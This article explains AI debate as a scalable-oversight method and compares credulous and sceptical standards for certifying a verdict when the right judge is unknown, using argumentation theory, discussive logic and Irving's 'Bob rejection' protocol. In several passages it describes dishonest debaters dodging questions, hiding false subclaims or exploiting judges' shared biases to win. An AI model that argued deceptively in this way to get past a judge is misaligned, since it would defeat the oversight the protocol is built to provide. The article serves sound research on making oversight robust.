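# When a debate verdict should count as certified: upheld by some plausible judge or by every plausible judge

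## Debates, judges and two standards for a verdict

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict to reward the debaters during training or to justify trusting the claim. Both uses depend heavily on the judge, and often nobody knows exactly which judge is the right one. For example, a software company may be sure that a good judge would care about both security and reliability, but not know which should come first. It then has several plausible judges, and they may disagree. The credulous standard certifies a verdict if at least one plausible judge upholds it, while the sceptical standard requires every plausible judge to uphold it.

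### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and picks a winner, following a simple instruction such as "choose whichever agent said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to let the opponent's false statements pass.

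The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who plays to win does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to test separately in each setting.

The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may change the judge's opinion, and the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change it again. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. The judge treats the outcome of that line as evidence about the lines they left out, assuming that a strong opponent would have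 taken a better one if it existed.

The same idea lets a judge settle questions too large to examine whole. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a huge number x. She must also state how many lie below x/2, which gives the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks a part, and so on until they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. If x is 2ⁿ, this takes about n rounds, while a direct count would have to cover 2ⁿ numbers. The small question that the judge answers directly at the end of such a debate is called a leaf question.

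Irving and colleagues also describe the game in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources that a solution requires. They replace the human judge with a function H that runs in polynomial time (the usual stand-in for "feasibly fast") and returns true or false. In a debate of two statements, Alice can win on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, if she has some statement x such that H returns true whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". With polynomially many of them, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who merely checks a finished answer reaches only NP, a class that most researchers believe to be much smaller. The judge enters these formulas only as H. Put in a different H, and the same question may get a different answer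 even though both debaters play perfectly.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems in ordinary language. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The researchers therefore adopted stricter, recursive rules. Each debater supports a position with a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers a single objection that the two sides still dispute. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last and narrowest round.

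Theorists ask for two guarantees from a protocol of this kind. Completeness means that an honest debater can get a true claim certified whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a false claim fails whatever a dishonest debater does. In the plain recursive protocol, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it, one debater (Alice) splits a problem into subproblems and answers each one, and the other (Bob) picks one answer to dispute. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also let Bob win by showing that Alice's way of splitting the claim is too sensitive to small errors. They prove that this protocol is complete, and sound with overwhelming probability, for claims that Alice can split without such sensitivity.

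Their example is a claim that stands if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers do, a mistake about one paper would reverse the result, and Bob can object on that ground. If she says that two thirds do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then check one paper at random from those she counts in favour, with at least a one in four chance of catching an error.

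These guarantees are relative to a judge. Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a fixed function that returns 0 or 1 for each question. They note that all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgment as a black-box oracle. Two people who would answer some leaf question differently correspond to two different oracles. The proofs apply to both oracles and provide no way to choose between them.

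### Why the right judge may be unknown

Sometimes the doubt is about values. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon imagines two people arguing over income tax. One wants to raise it to promote social equality, and the other objects that enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other's argument is good and still keep their own conclusion, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. If both judged the same debate, they could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake of fact or logic. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports something similar for a language model that judged debates on subjective questions. The judge's prior beliefs had a significant influence, and the experiment's design left no way to measure the judge's accuracy.

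Other questions have a correct answer that the judge may get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, models the person who answers the leaf questions as a function H from questions to probability distributions over answers. It then considers the assumption that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows where the errors are. Even a small ε leaves many possibilities open. Suppose a person has answered 100 equally likely yes-or-no questions and at most two of the answers are wrong. The correct set of answers may be the one given, any of the 100 that differ from it in one place, or any of the 4,950 that differ in two. Each of these 5,051 sets is a candidate for the right judge, if "judge" is used broadly to mean whatever turns a debate into a verdict.

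A judge's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Debate helps somewhat, but many verdicts are still wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with about half the judges set up to start from a false belief about the topic. Among human judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

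It is also unclear what kind of judge to look for. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges without priming them with a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about the same level to 79%, although the drop was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and compared them with language models that imitated their backgrounds and beliefs. With debate, the models reached 78.5% accuracy and the people 70.1%. With evidence like this, a developer could only guess which single judge is correct.

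### Defining the two standards

Call a judge admissible if nobody can rule it out as the right one, and let J be the set of all admissible judges. J may contain people, models, rankings of values or corrected versions of one person's answers. The definitions work however one draws the set, provided that it has at least one member. For a claim p:

- credulous certification: ∃ j ∈ J such that j upholds p (at least one admissible judge upholds it);
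- sceptical certification: ∀ j ∈ J, j upholds p (every admissible judge upholds it).

"Upholds" can mean two slightly different things. In theory, each judge defines a separate game, and j upholds p if the side defending p wins when both debaters play as well as they can before j. The games are separate because a debater who knew that the judge put reliability first, for example, would choose different arguments. In an experiment, it is more practical to record one debate and ask several judges for a verdict on it. The definitions fit both readings because they require only a verdict from each judge, but a result about one reading may not hold for the other.

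If J has only one member, the two standards certify the same claims. Otherwise the sceptical standard is stricter, because any claim that every judge upholds is also upheld by some judge. Adding a judge to J can only lengthen the list of credulously certified claims and shorten the list of sceptically certified ones, so doubt about the judge makes the credulous standard more permissive and the sceptical standard more demanding.

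There is an exact relation between them when every admissible judge decides the case one way or the other, so that each upholds either p or its denial, not-p, and never both. If all of them uphold p, none upholds not-p. Conversely, if none upholds not-p, each of them must uphold p. In symbols,

∀ j ∈ J (j upholds p) ⇔ ¬∃ j ∈ J (j upholds not-p).

So the sceptical standard certifies a claim exactly when the credulous standard does not certify its denial. Logicians call this relation a duality. The full list of claims certified under either standard is enough to work out the list for the other. The two standards give the same result when the judges are unanimous, but when the judges split over p, the credulous standard certifies both p and not-p, and the sceptical standard certifies neither.

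The duality fails if judges can abstain, and there are good reasons to let them. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Suppose nine admissible judges uphold p and a tenth concludes that nobody can answer the question. No judge upholds not-p, but the sceptical standard still does not certify p, because the tenth judge does not uphold it.

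### Extensions and audiences

Applying the words "credulous" and "sceptical" to a set of judges in an AI debate is an extrapolation from formal argumentation, the mathematical study of which arguments a person can reasonably accept when arguments conflict. Neither Irving and colleagues nor Bench-Capon uses the words this way. Formal argumentation shares both words with non-monotonic logic, the study of reasoning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions.

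The standard model, which Dung introduced in 1995, treats arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them, and ignores what the arguments are about. A set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks a member is attacked by some member in return. A preferred extension is a defensible set that no larger defensible set contains, and the same arguments and attacks can produce several. An argument has credulous acceptance if it belongs to at least one preferred extension, and sceptical acceptance if it belongs to all of them. In the simplest example, two arguments attack each other. Each forms a preferred extension on its own, so both have credulous acceptance and neither has sceptical acceptance. Modgil uses both terms in this sense in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, which proposes that formal dialogue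 between people and AI systems could help to align the systems with human values.

Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks assign a value to each argument and rank the values. Argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and B's value does not rank strictly above A's, so an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) call an ordering of the values an "audience", and an ordering that ranks every value against every other a "specific audience". An argument is subjectively accepted if at least one specific audience accepts it, and objectively accepted if every specific audience does. Three values allow six specific audiences and ten allow more than 3.6 million, and both kinds of acceptance are computationally hard to decide in general.

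The choice between credulous and sceptical acceptance usually disappears for a single specific audience. Bench-Capon points out that once the audience's ranking of values is fixed, there is only one preferred extension, as long as no arguments with the same value attack each other in a circle. Any remaining disagreement is then between audiences.

This is why the two ranges need separate names. Credulous and sceptical acceptance, in the older sense, range over the preferred extensions of one framework, while credulous and sceptical certification range over judges. If J is the set of specific audiences, credulous certification of an argument matches subjective acceptance and sceptical certification matches objective acceptance, not credulous and sceptical acceptance. The results can differ a good deal. Kim and colleagues work through six arguments about a city development project, with sustainability,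 economics and traffic as the values. Without values, the framework has a single preferred extension, which contains only one of the arguments. With values, each argument is accepted by at least one of the six audiences, and two are accepted by all of them.

An argument can persuade every audience even if another argument attacks it. In a case that Bench-Capon takes from the legal literature, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin and saves his life by taking some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. The values at stake are life and property. One argument, based on property, is that Hal must compensate Carla. The only argument attacking it, based on life, is that nobody should die because of poverty. If property ranks higher, the attack fails. If life ranks higher, the attack would succeed, but another argument based on life, that nobody may save themselves by endangering someone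 else, defeats the poverty argument. Hal must therefore compensate Carla on either ranking. This result depends on which arguments are included. If Carla is a pharmacist who does not need the insulin herself, the argument about endangering someone else does not apply, and someone who puts life first no longer has to accept that Hal must compensate her.

### Six judges and a software update

Return to the software company, which must decide whether to release an update. Alice defends the release and Bob opposes it. Their debate has three arguments:

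- a: release the update, because it closes a security hole (value: security);
- b: the update may break the service (value: reliability), which attacks a;
- c: delay is costly (value: speed), which attacks b.

Each admissible judge has one of the six possible rankings of security, reliability and speed, and applies Bench-Capon's rule that an attack fails only if the target's value ranks strictly higher than the attacker's. Every judge accepts c because nothing attacks it. A judge accepts b only if c's attack on it fails, which happens when reliability ranks above speed. A judge accepts a if b's attack on it fails, which happens when security ranks above reliability, or if c has defeated b. A judge who accepts a upholds "release", and any other judge upholds "do not release".

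| Judge's ranking, highest first | Does c defeat b? | Arguments the judge accepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| security, reliability, speed | no | a, b, c | release |
| security, speed, reliability | yes | a, c | release |
| speed, security, reliability | yes | a, c | release |
| speed, reliability, security | yes | a, c | release |
| reliability, security, speed | no | b, c | do not release |
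| reliability, speed, security | no | b, c | do not release |

Four judges uphold "release", and the two who put reliability first uphold "do not release". The credulous standard therefore certifies both verdicts, and the sceptical standard certifies neither. The only argument that all six judges accept is that delay is costly, which does not settle whether to release.

The judge in the top row accepts both a and b. This judge agrees that the update may break the service but would release it anyway, because security matters more. Three judges accept Bob's argument but only two would hold the update back, so the question for each judge should be whether to release the update.

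The judge who ranks speed first and security last reaches "release" for a different reason. Bob's argument would have defeated Alice's, but c, her argument about delay, defeated Bob's. Without c, this judge would have upheld "do not release", and the six judges would have split three to three.

Without the values, c defeats b, a survives, and the framework has one preferred extension, which contains a and c. So a is sceptically accepted in the older sense, even though it fails the sceptical standard for judges. The reverse happens in the city project, where one argument persuades every audience but lies outside the only preferred extension of the framework without values. Acceptance in every extension and acceptance by every judge are therefore independent properties.

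If the company found good reason to exclude both rankings that put reliability first, J would shrink to four judges and both standards would certify "release". As long as one of those rankings remains, the sceptical standard certifies neither verdict and the credulous standard still certifies "do not release", even if a hundred other judges would uphold "release".

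## The case for certifying what some admissible judge upholds

When the credulous standard certifies both "release" and "do not release", as in the software example, the company still has to decide. The standard is more useful for modest tasks, such as showing that a reasonable person could hold a position or flagging a possible flaw for someone to check. Most of the case for it comes from argumentation theory and logic, not from work on AI debate.

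### Reasonable disagreement

People in a dispute may want to know what everyone can agree on, which Bench-Capon identifies with the arguments that have sceptical acceptance. But someone whose argument falls outside this consensus may still want to show that it is defensible, and for that the argument only has to belong to one preferred extension. In the dispute over income tax, the opponent of the increase only has to show that someone who puts enterprise first could reject it after hearing all the arguments, without having to persuade someone who puts equality first.

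Bench-Capon takes this view of persuasion from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people can be rational without having a proof. An argument gets its force from values its audience shares, so it can persuade them and leave others unmoved. If reason does not settle whether equality or enterprise comes first, requiring every judge to agree is too strict, because reason cannot produce that agreement. A verdict on such a question is defensible if it follows from one defensible ranking of the values.

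The credulous standard still rules some claims out. In the case of Hal, who takes Carla's insulin to save his own life, one argument is that a person may do anything to stay alive. This argument loses to the argument that Hal is endangering Carla's life if life ranks above property, and to the argument that he must compensate her if property ranks above life. Bench-Capon calls arguments like this, which fail under every ranking, indefensible.

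Judges also cannot use their ranking of values to override the facts, because Bench-Capon lets a factual argument defeat any argument it attacks. Suppose Carla is a pharmacist, and someone objects that Hal has endangered another diabetic who relies on her stock. Someone else replies that Carla has plenty of insulin. That reply defeats the objection even for people who put life first, unless someone can answer it, for example by pointing out that Hal could not have known. So reasonable disagreement about values does not support a verdict that depends on a factual mistake.

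### Mistaken judges

For questions with a correct answer, the credulous standard also prevents a single mistaken judge from blocking a true claim, which can happen under the sceptical standard. Suppose the right judge is in J and the debate protocol is complete for that judge, so an honest debater can win with any true claim. Then that judge upholds every true claim, and the credulous standard certifies them all. This holds even if nobody knows which judge is right and all the others are wrong.

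Under the credulous standard, a single confused judge can also get a false claim certified. Suppose ten judges each err independently on 5% of claims. All ten uphold a true claim only about 60% of the time, while at least one upholds it almost always. But at least one also upholds a false claim about 40% of the time. The credulous standard is better when losing a true claim does more harm than keeping a false one. This is the case, for example, when a developer is drawing up a shortlist for closer examination, because a later check can remove a false claim from the list but can't recover a true one left off it.

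The guarantee also assumes a separate debate for each judge. In a single recorded debate, the honest debater may choose arguments that suit the wrong judge, and the right judge may then reject a true claim.

### Discussive logic

In classical logic, a claim and its denial together imply every other claim. From p it follows that "p or q" is true, for any q. From "p or q" and not-p, q follows. Anyone who treated the two certificates in the software example as ordinary premises could therefore prove anything.

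The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski found a way to prevent this in *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1999), the English version of a paper he read in Toruń in March 1948. His "discussive logic" covers systems that combine the statements of several people in a discussion, who may contradict one another even if each is consistent. His solution, in a passage that da Costa and Doria quote in *On Jaśkowski's Discussive Logics*, was to attach a reservation to every statement: "in accordance with the opinion of one of the participants".

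He expressed the reservation with ◊, which normally means "possibly", and used S5, a standard logic of possibility. A model in S5 contains "worlds", and ◊p is true if p is true in at least one of them. Here each world represents one participant's opinions. Nasieniewski and Nicolás-Francisco (2025), in *On some concepts constituting discussive logic*, explain ◊ as the point of view of an external observer, who regards each participant's assertion as possible. If the worlds represent admissible judges instead, ◊p means that the credulous standard certifies p.

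Suppose one participant holds p, another holds not-p, and neither holds q. Then ◊p and ◊not-p are true, but ◊q is false. The classical proof of q fails because its last step needs both "p or q" and not-p. The first participant holds "p or q" and the second holds not-p, but nobody holds both. For the same reason, two statements in a discussion do not always entail their conjunction. *On Paracomplete Versions of Jaśkowski's Discussive Logic* gives Jaśkowski's explanation that different participants may have put them forward.

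Ordinary "if–then" statements cause similar trouble. Suppose Anna believes that the update will break the service but wants to release it anyway. Ben believes that it will not break the service, and agrees that if it would, the company should hold it back. Combining Anna's belief with Ben's conditional yields "hold it back", which neither of them believes. Jaśkowski therefore introduced a discussive conditional, which he defined as

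p →d q = ◊p → q,

or "if someone has asserted p, then q". If Ben accepts this stronger conditional, Anna's assertion is enough to commit him to holding the update back, and the conclusion then belongs to an actual participant.

In a second paper, published in 1949, Jaśkowski added a discussive "and". De Martin Polo explains in *Discussive Logic* that "p and q" in this sense means p ∧ ◊q, or "p, and someone has asserted q". An observer can use it to record two conflicting statements together without attributing both to the same person, and the combination does not imply every statement.

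Omori and Sedlár (2025), in *A note on formalizing discussive logic*, examine a simpler version of discussive logic in which each basic statement p becomes "someone holds p" and the other logical words keep their usual meaning. "Not p" then becomes "nobody holds p", which contradicts "someone holds p". They prove that the result is just classical logic, in which a contradiction again implies everything. For the same reason, a certificate for "do not release" under the credulous standard has to mean that some judge upholds "do not release". If it meant that no judge upholds "release", certificates for "release" and "do not release" could never coexist.

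### Putting a name on the certificate

Jaśkowski's symbol records that someone holds a view but not who. Omori and Sedlár propose giving each participant a separate operator. With two participants, "someone holds p" becomes

□₁p ∨ □₂p,

or "participant 1 holds p, or participant 2 does". They represent a participant's opinions by all the possible situations compatible with those opinions, and the participant holds p if p is true in every one of them. This leaves room for people who have no view on p. In the S5 version, by contrast, each participant has an opinion on everything. Separate operators therefore also suit judges who can abstain.

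A credulous certificate is much more useful if it names the judge. Its definition requires only that a suitable judge exists, but the obvious way to prove this is to produce one, so including the name usually takes little extra work. In the software example, the certificate for "do not release" could add "for anyone who puts reliability first". A company could then act on the certificate or set it aside, depending on whether it shares that priority. Under the sceptical standard, the company would learn only that the judges are not unanimous.

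The label does not always have to give a complete ranking. Bench-Capon notes that when there are more than two values, an argument may be acceptable on a partial ranking, so people can agree on it while disagreeing about the order of some values. To reach "do not release", for example, the judges have to put reliability first, but they can rank security and speed in either order.

A similar idea appears in research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that responds to a question with the whole range of reasonable answers. The paper calls this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. It distinguishes such a model from one that users can steer towards a particular perspective,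 and from one whose answers match the distribution of opinion in a population.

Overton pluralism and the credulous standard both accept an answer even if others are also reasonable. But an Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so the reader sees the alternatives. If both "release" and "do not release" are certified, the definition of credulous certification allows a developer to publish only the certificate for "release". The standard is easier to defend if the developer has to publish both certificates, each with the ranking that supports it. Even a complete list can mislead people about how much support each answer has, since an answer that one judge in a hundred upholds may appear beside one that the other ninety-nine uphold.

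### Objections and search

The credulous standard is well suited to deciding which objections deserve attention. Suppose one judge out of ten upholds Bob's claim that the update contains a serious bug, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that this judge is right. If the bug would cost $200,000 and an inspection that would find it costs $2,000, the inspection prevents an average loss of $20,000 and would be worth paying for at any probability above 1%. If the company required all ten judges to agree before inspecting, it would miss this saving.

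Human debates often work this way. Under the rules in *Risk Agoras* (2013), a formal framework for scientific debate, any participant may challenge any claim, and whoever made the claim must then give an argument for it. A challenge needs no second supporter, but it does not by itself defeat the claim. The claimant can respond by qualifying the claim, and owes no further defence if nobody produces a counterargument.

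An objection that one judge upholds should likewise lead to inspection, not automatic rejection. In the software example, a judge who accepts Bob's objection may still favour release. The objection is a reason to test the update, and the test may show how likely a failure is or how to prevent one.

Considering several incompatible hypotheses can also help in the search for an explanation. Jaśkowski had this in mind as well as discussions between people. In a passage that De Martin Polo quotes, he observes that physicists sometimes lack one consistent theory for all their results and use different hypotheses for different groups of phenomena. Some of these hypotheses predict correctly in certain cases and fail in others, so physicists use them without expecting to accept them permanently. A developer looking for the cause of an AI system's odd behaviour could likewise test every explanation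 that at least one judge finds convincing.

This policy becomes expensive when objections are easy to make. At $2,000 per inspection, checking a thousand objections, each upheld by only one judge, would cost $2 million, and most might be baseless. The company would then need to rank them, for example by the size of the possible loss and the past accuracy of the judge who upheld each one.

### When the label comes off

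All four arguments depend on reading a credulous certificate as "acceptable to judge j", which is a weaker claim than "true" or "safe to act on". Similarly, in the logic S5, p implies ◊p ("possibly p"), but ◊p does not imply p. Anyone who reads the certificate as "true" or "safe to act on" adds a claim that the discussion did not establish.

How useful the weaker statement is depends on why the judges differ. If they rank values differently, readers can compare a label such as "acceptable to a judge who puts reliability first" with their own priorities. But a label may be uninformative if the judges are possible corrections of one person's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no answers with at most two errors, for each answer, some candidate for the right judge reverses it and another keeps it. The credulous standard would therefore certify both "yes" and "no" for all 100 questions,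 and a label such as "according to the candidate that changes answer 17" gives readers no reason to prefer either.

The label may also need to include definitions of its terms. Jaśkowski's reservation covered people who use the same terms in slightly different senses. One judge might uphold "the update is safe" because it keeps attackers out, while another denies it because the service may crash. A manager who sees only "certified safe" may rely on a kind of safety that neither judge considered.

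Labels are easier to keep when a person reads the certificate before making a decision than in training, where the developer turns the verdict into a reward. If a debater earns one point whenever any judge upholds its claim, the point is the same whichever judge that was, and training reinforces the claim as if it were correct. The developer could keep the reward tied to a known judge by choosing one in advance, telling the debaters which one, and rewarding them only for that judge's verdict. A debater could then no longer earn the reward by finding another judge who agrees.

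## The case for certifying only what every admissible judge upholds

The main argument for the sceptical standard is that a single good judge in J, even an unidentified one, is enough to prevent false claims from being certified. Unlike a credulous certificate, which is useful only if it names the judge, a sceptical certificate is useful without a name because every judge who might be the right one upholds the claim. The sceptical standard therefore suits training rewards and decisions that are hard to reverse, where the judge's name is easily lost or does little good.

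### One right judge is enough

Suppose that J contains the right judge, j\*, and that the debate protocol is sound for j\*, so j\* never upholds a false claim. If the sceptical standard certifies p, every judge in J upholds p, including j\*, so p is true. The other judges may block true claims, but they can't get a false one certified, however confused or biased they are.

The argument also works when soundness is only probable. If a false claim has at most a 1% chance of winning before j\*, it has at most a 1% chance of winning before all the judges in J, since j\* is one of them. This limit holds however many judges J contains, whether or not their mistakes are independent.

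Requiring every judge to uphold a claim also works for a single recorded debate, provided that Bob plays well. He only has to stop Alice from convincing one judge. If her claim is false, he has a line of argument that stops her from convincing j\*, and he may have others that work with other judges. He can use any of them, so he does not need to know which judge is right.

This argument depends on J containing a judge who gets the case right. If every available person shares the same mistake, their unanimous verdict proves nothing. One solution is to include hypothetical judges, such as corrected versions of a real person.

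### Random and systematic errors

Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed AI debate in 2018, takes this approach in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). He starts with a procedure M that would give a safe answer if anyone had the resources to run it in full. M queries H, a function that represents the person who answers the leaf questions. H returns a probability distribution over answers because people do not always answer the same question in the same way.

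M is typically a tree of claims and subclaims, with the questions to H at the leaves. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Their example of M would break a claim down in every possible way, follow every subclaim as far as it goes and consult simulated human judges at every leaf. Debate takes less computation because it follows only one path through the tree, and it should reach the same result.

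For M to be safe with a real person as H, it has to cope with that person's errors. Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones. If someone answers a question correctly 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of three answers is correct about 90% of the time. But if the person always gets the question wrong, repeating it doesn't help, and M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists several causes of systematic errors, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

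Repeating the whole debate has the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking an AI-written research paper in n debates and using it only if it is judged true in all of them. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But if it passes because it appeals to a bias that the judges share, it could easily pass all five. The sceptical standard gives more protection only if J contains a judge without that bias.

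In practice, Irving expects developers to have a procedure N that would be safe if H made no errors but is unsafe with real people. He therefore adds an assumption G, that H does not make too many errors, and looks for a protocol that is safe whenever G is true. The developer could either change the rules of the debate or keep the rules and make N more robust. Irving's candidate for G is the assumption described earlier, that H errs in unknown places on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. He leaves errors in known places to other methods.

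### Letting Bob choose the judge

Irving then changes the rules of a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. He calls the change "Bob rejection". It works as follows:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which gives every possible question a 1 (flagged) or a 0 (not flagged).
2. Bob may flag at most a fraction ε of questions, so Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x comes from μ.
3. When the debate puts an unflagged question to H, H's answer stands.
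4. When the debate puts a flagged question to H, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

In the earlier example of 100 equally likely yes-or-no questions, an ε of 2% lets Bob flag two. If Alice's claim depends on a "yes" to question 17 alone, Bob flags that question, changes the answer to "no" and wins. If her claim needs a majority of five answers and H says "yes" to all five, Bob can change only two, and Alice still wins three to two. But if H says "no" to one of the five, Bob's two changes leave her with only two "yes" answers, and she loses.

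Bob's flags and new answers together amount to a new judge, who agrees with H except on at most a fraction ε of questions. If each judge gives one fixed answer to each question, Bob can choose any member of

J = { j : Pr(j(x) ≠ H(x)) ≤ ε },

where x again comes from μ. In the example, J consists of the 5,051 possible sets of answers with at most two changes. To be sure of winning, Alice has to be able to win before all of them, which is what the sceptical standard requires. Irving himself doesn't describe the rule as a choice between judges or call it sceptical. This interpretation also assumes that Bob gives the same answer if a flagged question comes up twice, which the rule does not require.

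Assumption G now means that the judge who answers every question correctly belongs to J. If Alice's claim is false, an honest Bob can flag the questions that H gets wrong and supply the correct answers. The debate then proceeds as if H made no errors, which is the case in which N is safe. If her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can replace correct answers with wrong ones in the same way. The rule provides no way to tell correct replacements from wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that holds up against both.

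Irving claims, without proof, that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors on a fraction ε of questions. He is less certain about debaters with limited computing power, because Bob can then flag only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, which makes J smaller. If people's mistakes follow no pattern that Bob can describe, the correct judge may no longer be in J, and the soundness argument fails.

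The idea has not yet been combined with the newer debate protocols. In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether a version of this protocol could let Bob stop the human judge from being asked questions that exploit systematic bias.

### Arguments that survive errors

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define a similar kind of robustness for proofs by a single AI system with no opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives change. If a human judge gives the answers, any other judge who would answer at most that fraction differently would produce the same output. They argue that because human judgment is error-prone, a result does not mean much if changing a few answers would reverse it.

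They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Taking the majority helps only if most of those people do not make the same mistake. Their definition also differs slightly from Irving's, because their ε is a share of the answers the computation uses, while his is a share of all questions in μ.

Long chains of reasoning are especially fragile. If a conclusion needs 100 steps and a person has an independent 99% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of judging them all correctly is about 37%. Li and colleagues measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, the value is 100. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a false step by checking one at random. In the earlier example, where Alice says that two thirds of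 the papers support her claim, the value is 4, which corresponds to Bob's 1 in 4 chance.

Their protocol limits this value to stop Alice from hiding a false subclaim, and Li and colleagues assume the human answers are correct. But an argument that depends less on any single step is also less vulnerable to human error, so the limit is useful when the judge is uncertain too.

Alice needs only one robust argument for her claim. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* rejects an argument if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims would overturn it, but Alice only needs to find one stable way to divide up the problem. Irving's equilibrium claim also requires just one robust argument, no matter how many fragile ones exist for the same conclusion.

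### One argument for all judges, or one for each

"Alice can win before every judge" can mean that she has a winning argument for each judge, possibly a different one each time, or that a single argument wins before all of them. Call these the judge-by-judge reading and the common-argument reading. If W(a, j) means that argument a wins before judge j, they are:

- judge by judge: ∀ j ∈ J ∃ a W(a, j);
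- common argument: ∃ a ∀ j ∈ J W(a, j).

The common-argument reading is stronger because it requires a single argument that wins before every judge, while the other reading allows a different argument for each judge. Suppose Alice claims that the update will not break the service, and she has time to present a test report or a code review, but not both. One admissible judge trusts only tests and another trusts only reviews. Alice can convince either judge if she knows which one she is facing, but neither piece of evidence convinces both. If the rules let her present both pieces, they form a common argument. The difference between the readings therefore depends partly on how much Alice can fit into one argument.

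Defining upholding through a separate game for each judge follows the judge-by-judge reading. If all the judges instead see one recorded debate, the same argument has to work for all of them.

Irving's equilibrium claim, that some argument survives the errors, sounds like the common-argument reading. But his practical protocol has a different order of play. Bob's classifier would be too large to write down, so Irving replaces it with Cliff, a copy of Bob saved once Bob has seen the question under debate. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether to reject a particular question to H, and Cliff returns to the saved state after each reply. The protocol samples questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

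Alice can therefore find out which questions Bob has flagged before she chooses her argument, but not what he will write in reply to them. This places the protocol between the two readings:

| What Alice knows when she chooses her argument | What she needs to be sure of winning |
|---|---|
| Bob's flags and his new answers | a winning argument for each judge |
| Bob's flags only (the Cliff protocol) | for each set of flags, an argument that wins whatever Bob writes |
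| neither | one argument that wins before every judge |

Each row requires at least as much of Alice as the row above it. Suppose the test report and the code review each depend on one question to H, and Bob can flag only one question. Under the Cliff protocol, Alice sees which question he has flagged and presents the evidence that depends on the other one. She wins even though neither piece of evidence would convince every judge.

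The Cliff protocol can also be harder for Alice than the judge-by-judge reading. Suppose a company has one software licence for Europe and another for America, and Alice has to name the licence that covers its server. Bob has flagged where the server is as a question. Whichever licence Alice names, Bob then writes the other region as the location, so she loses even though she has a winning argument for each location.

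Irving's claim fits the Cliff protocol if "argument" means a complete plan, with a response to every classifier Bob might choose. "Present the review if Bob flags the tests, and the tests otherwise" is one such plan. But a developer could not write it down once and show it to every judge. To get a common argument, the developer would have to make Alice commit to her whole argument before Bob chooses his flags.

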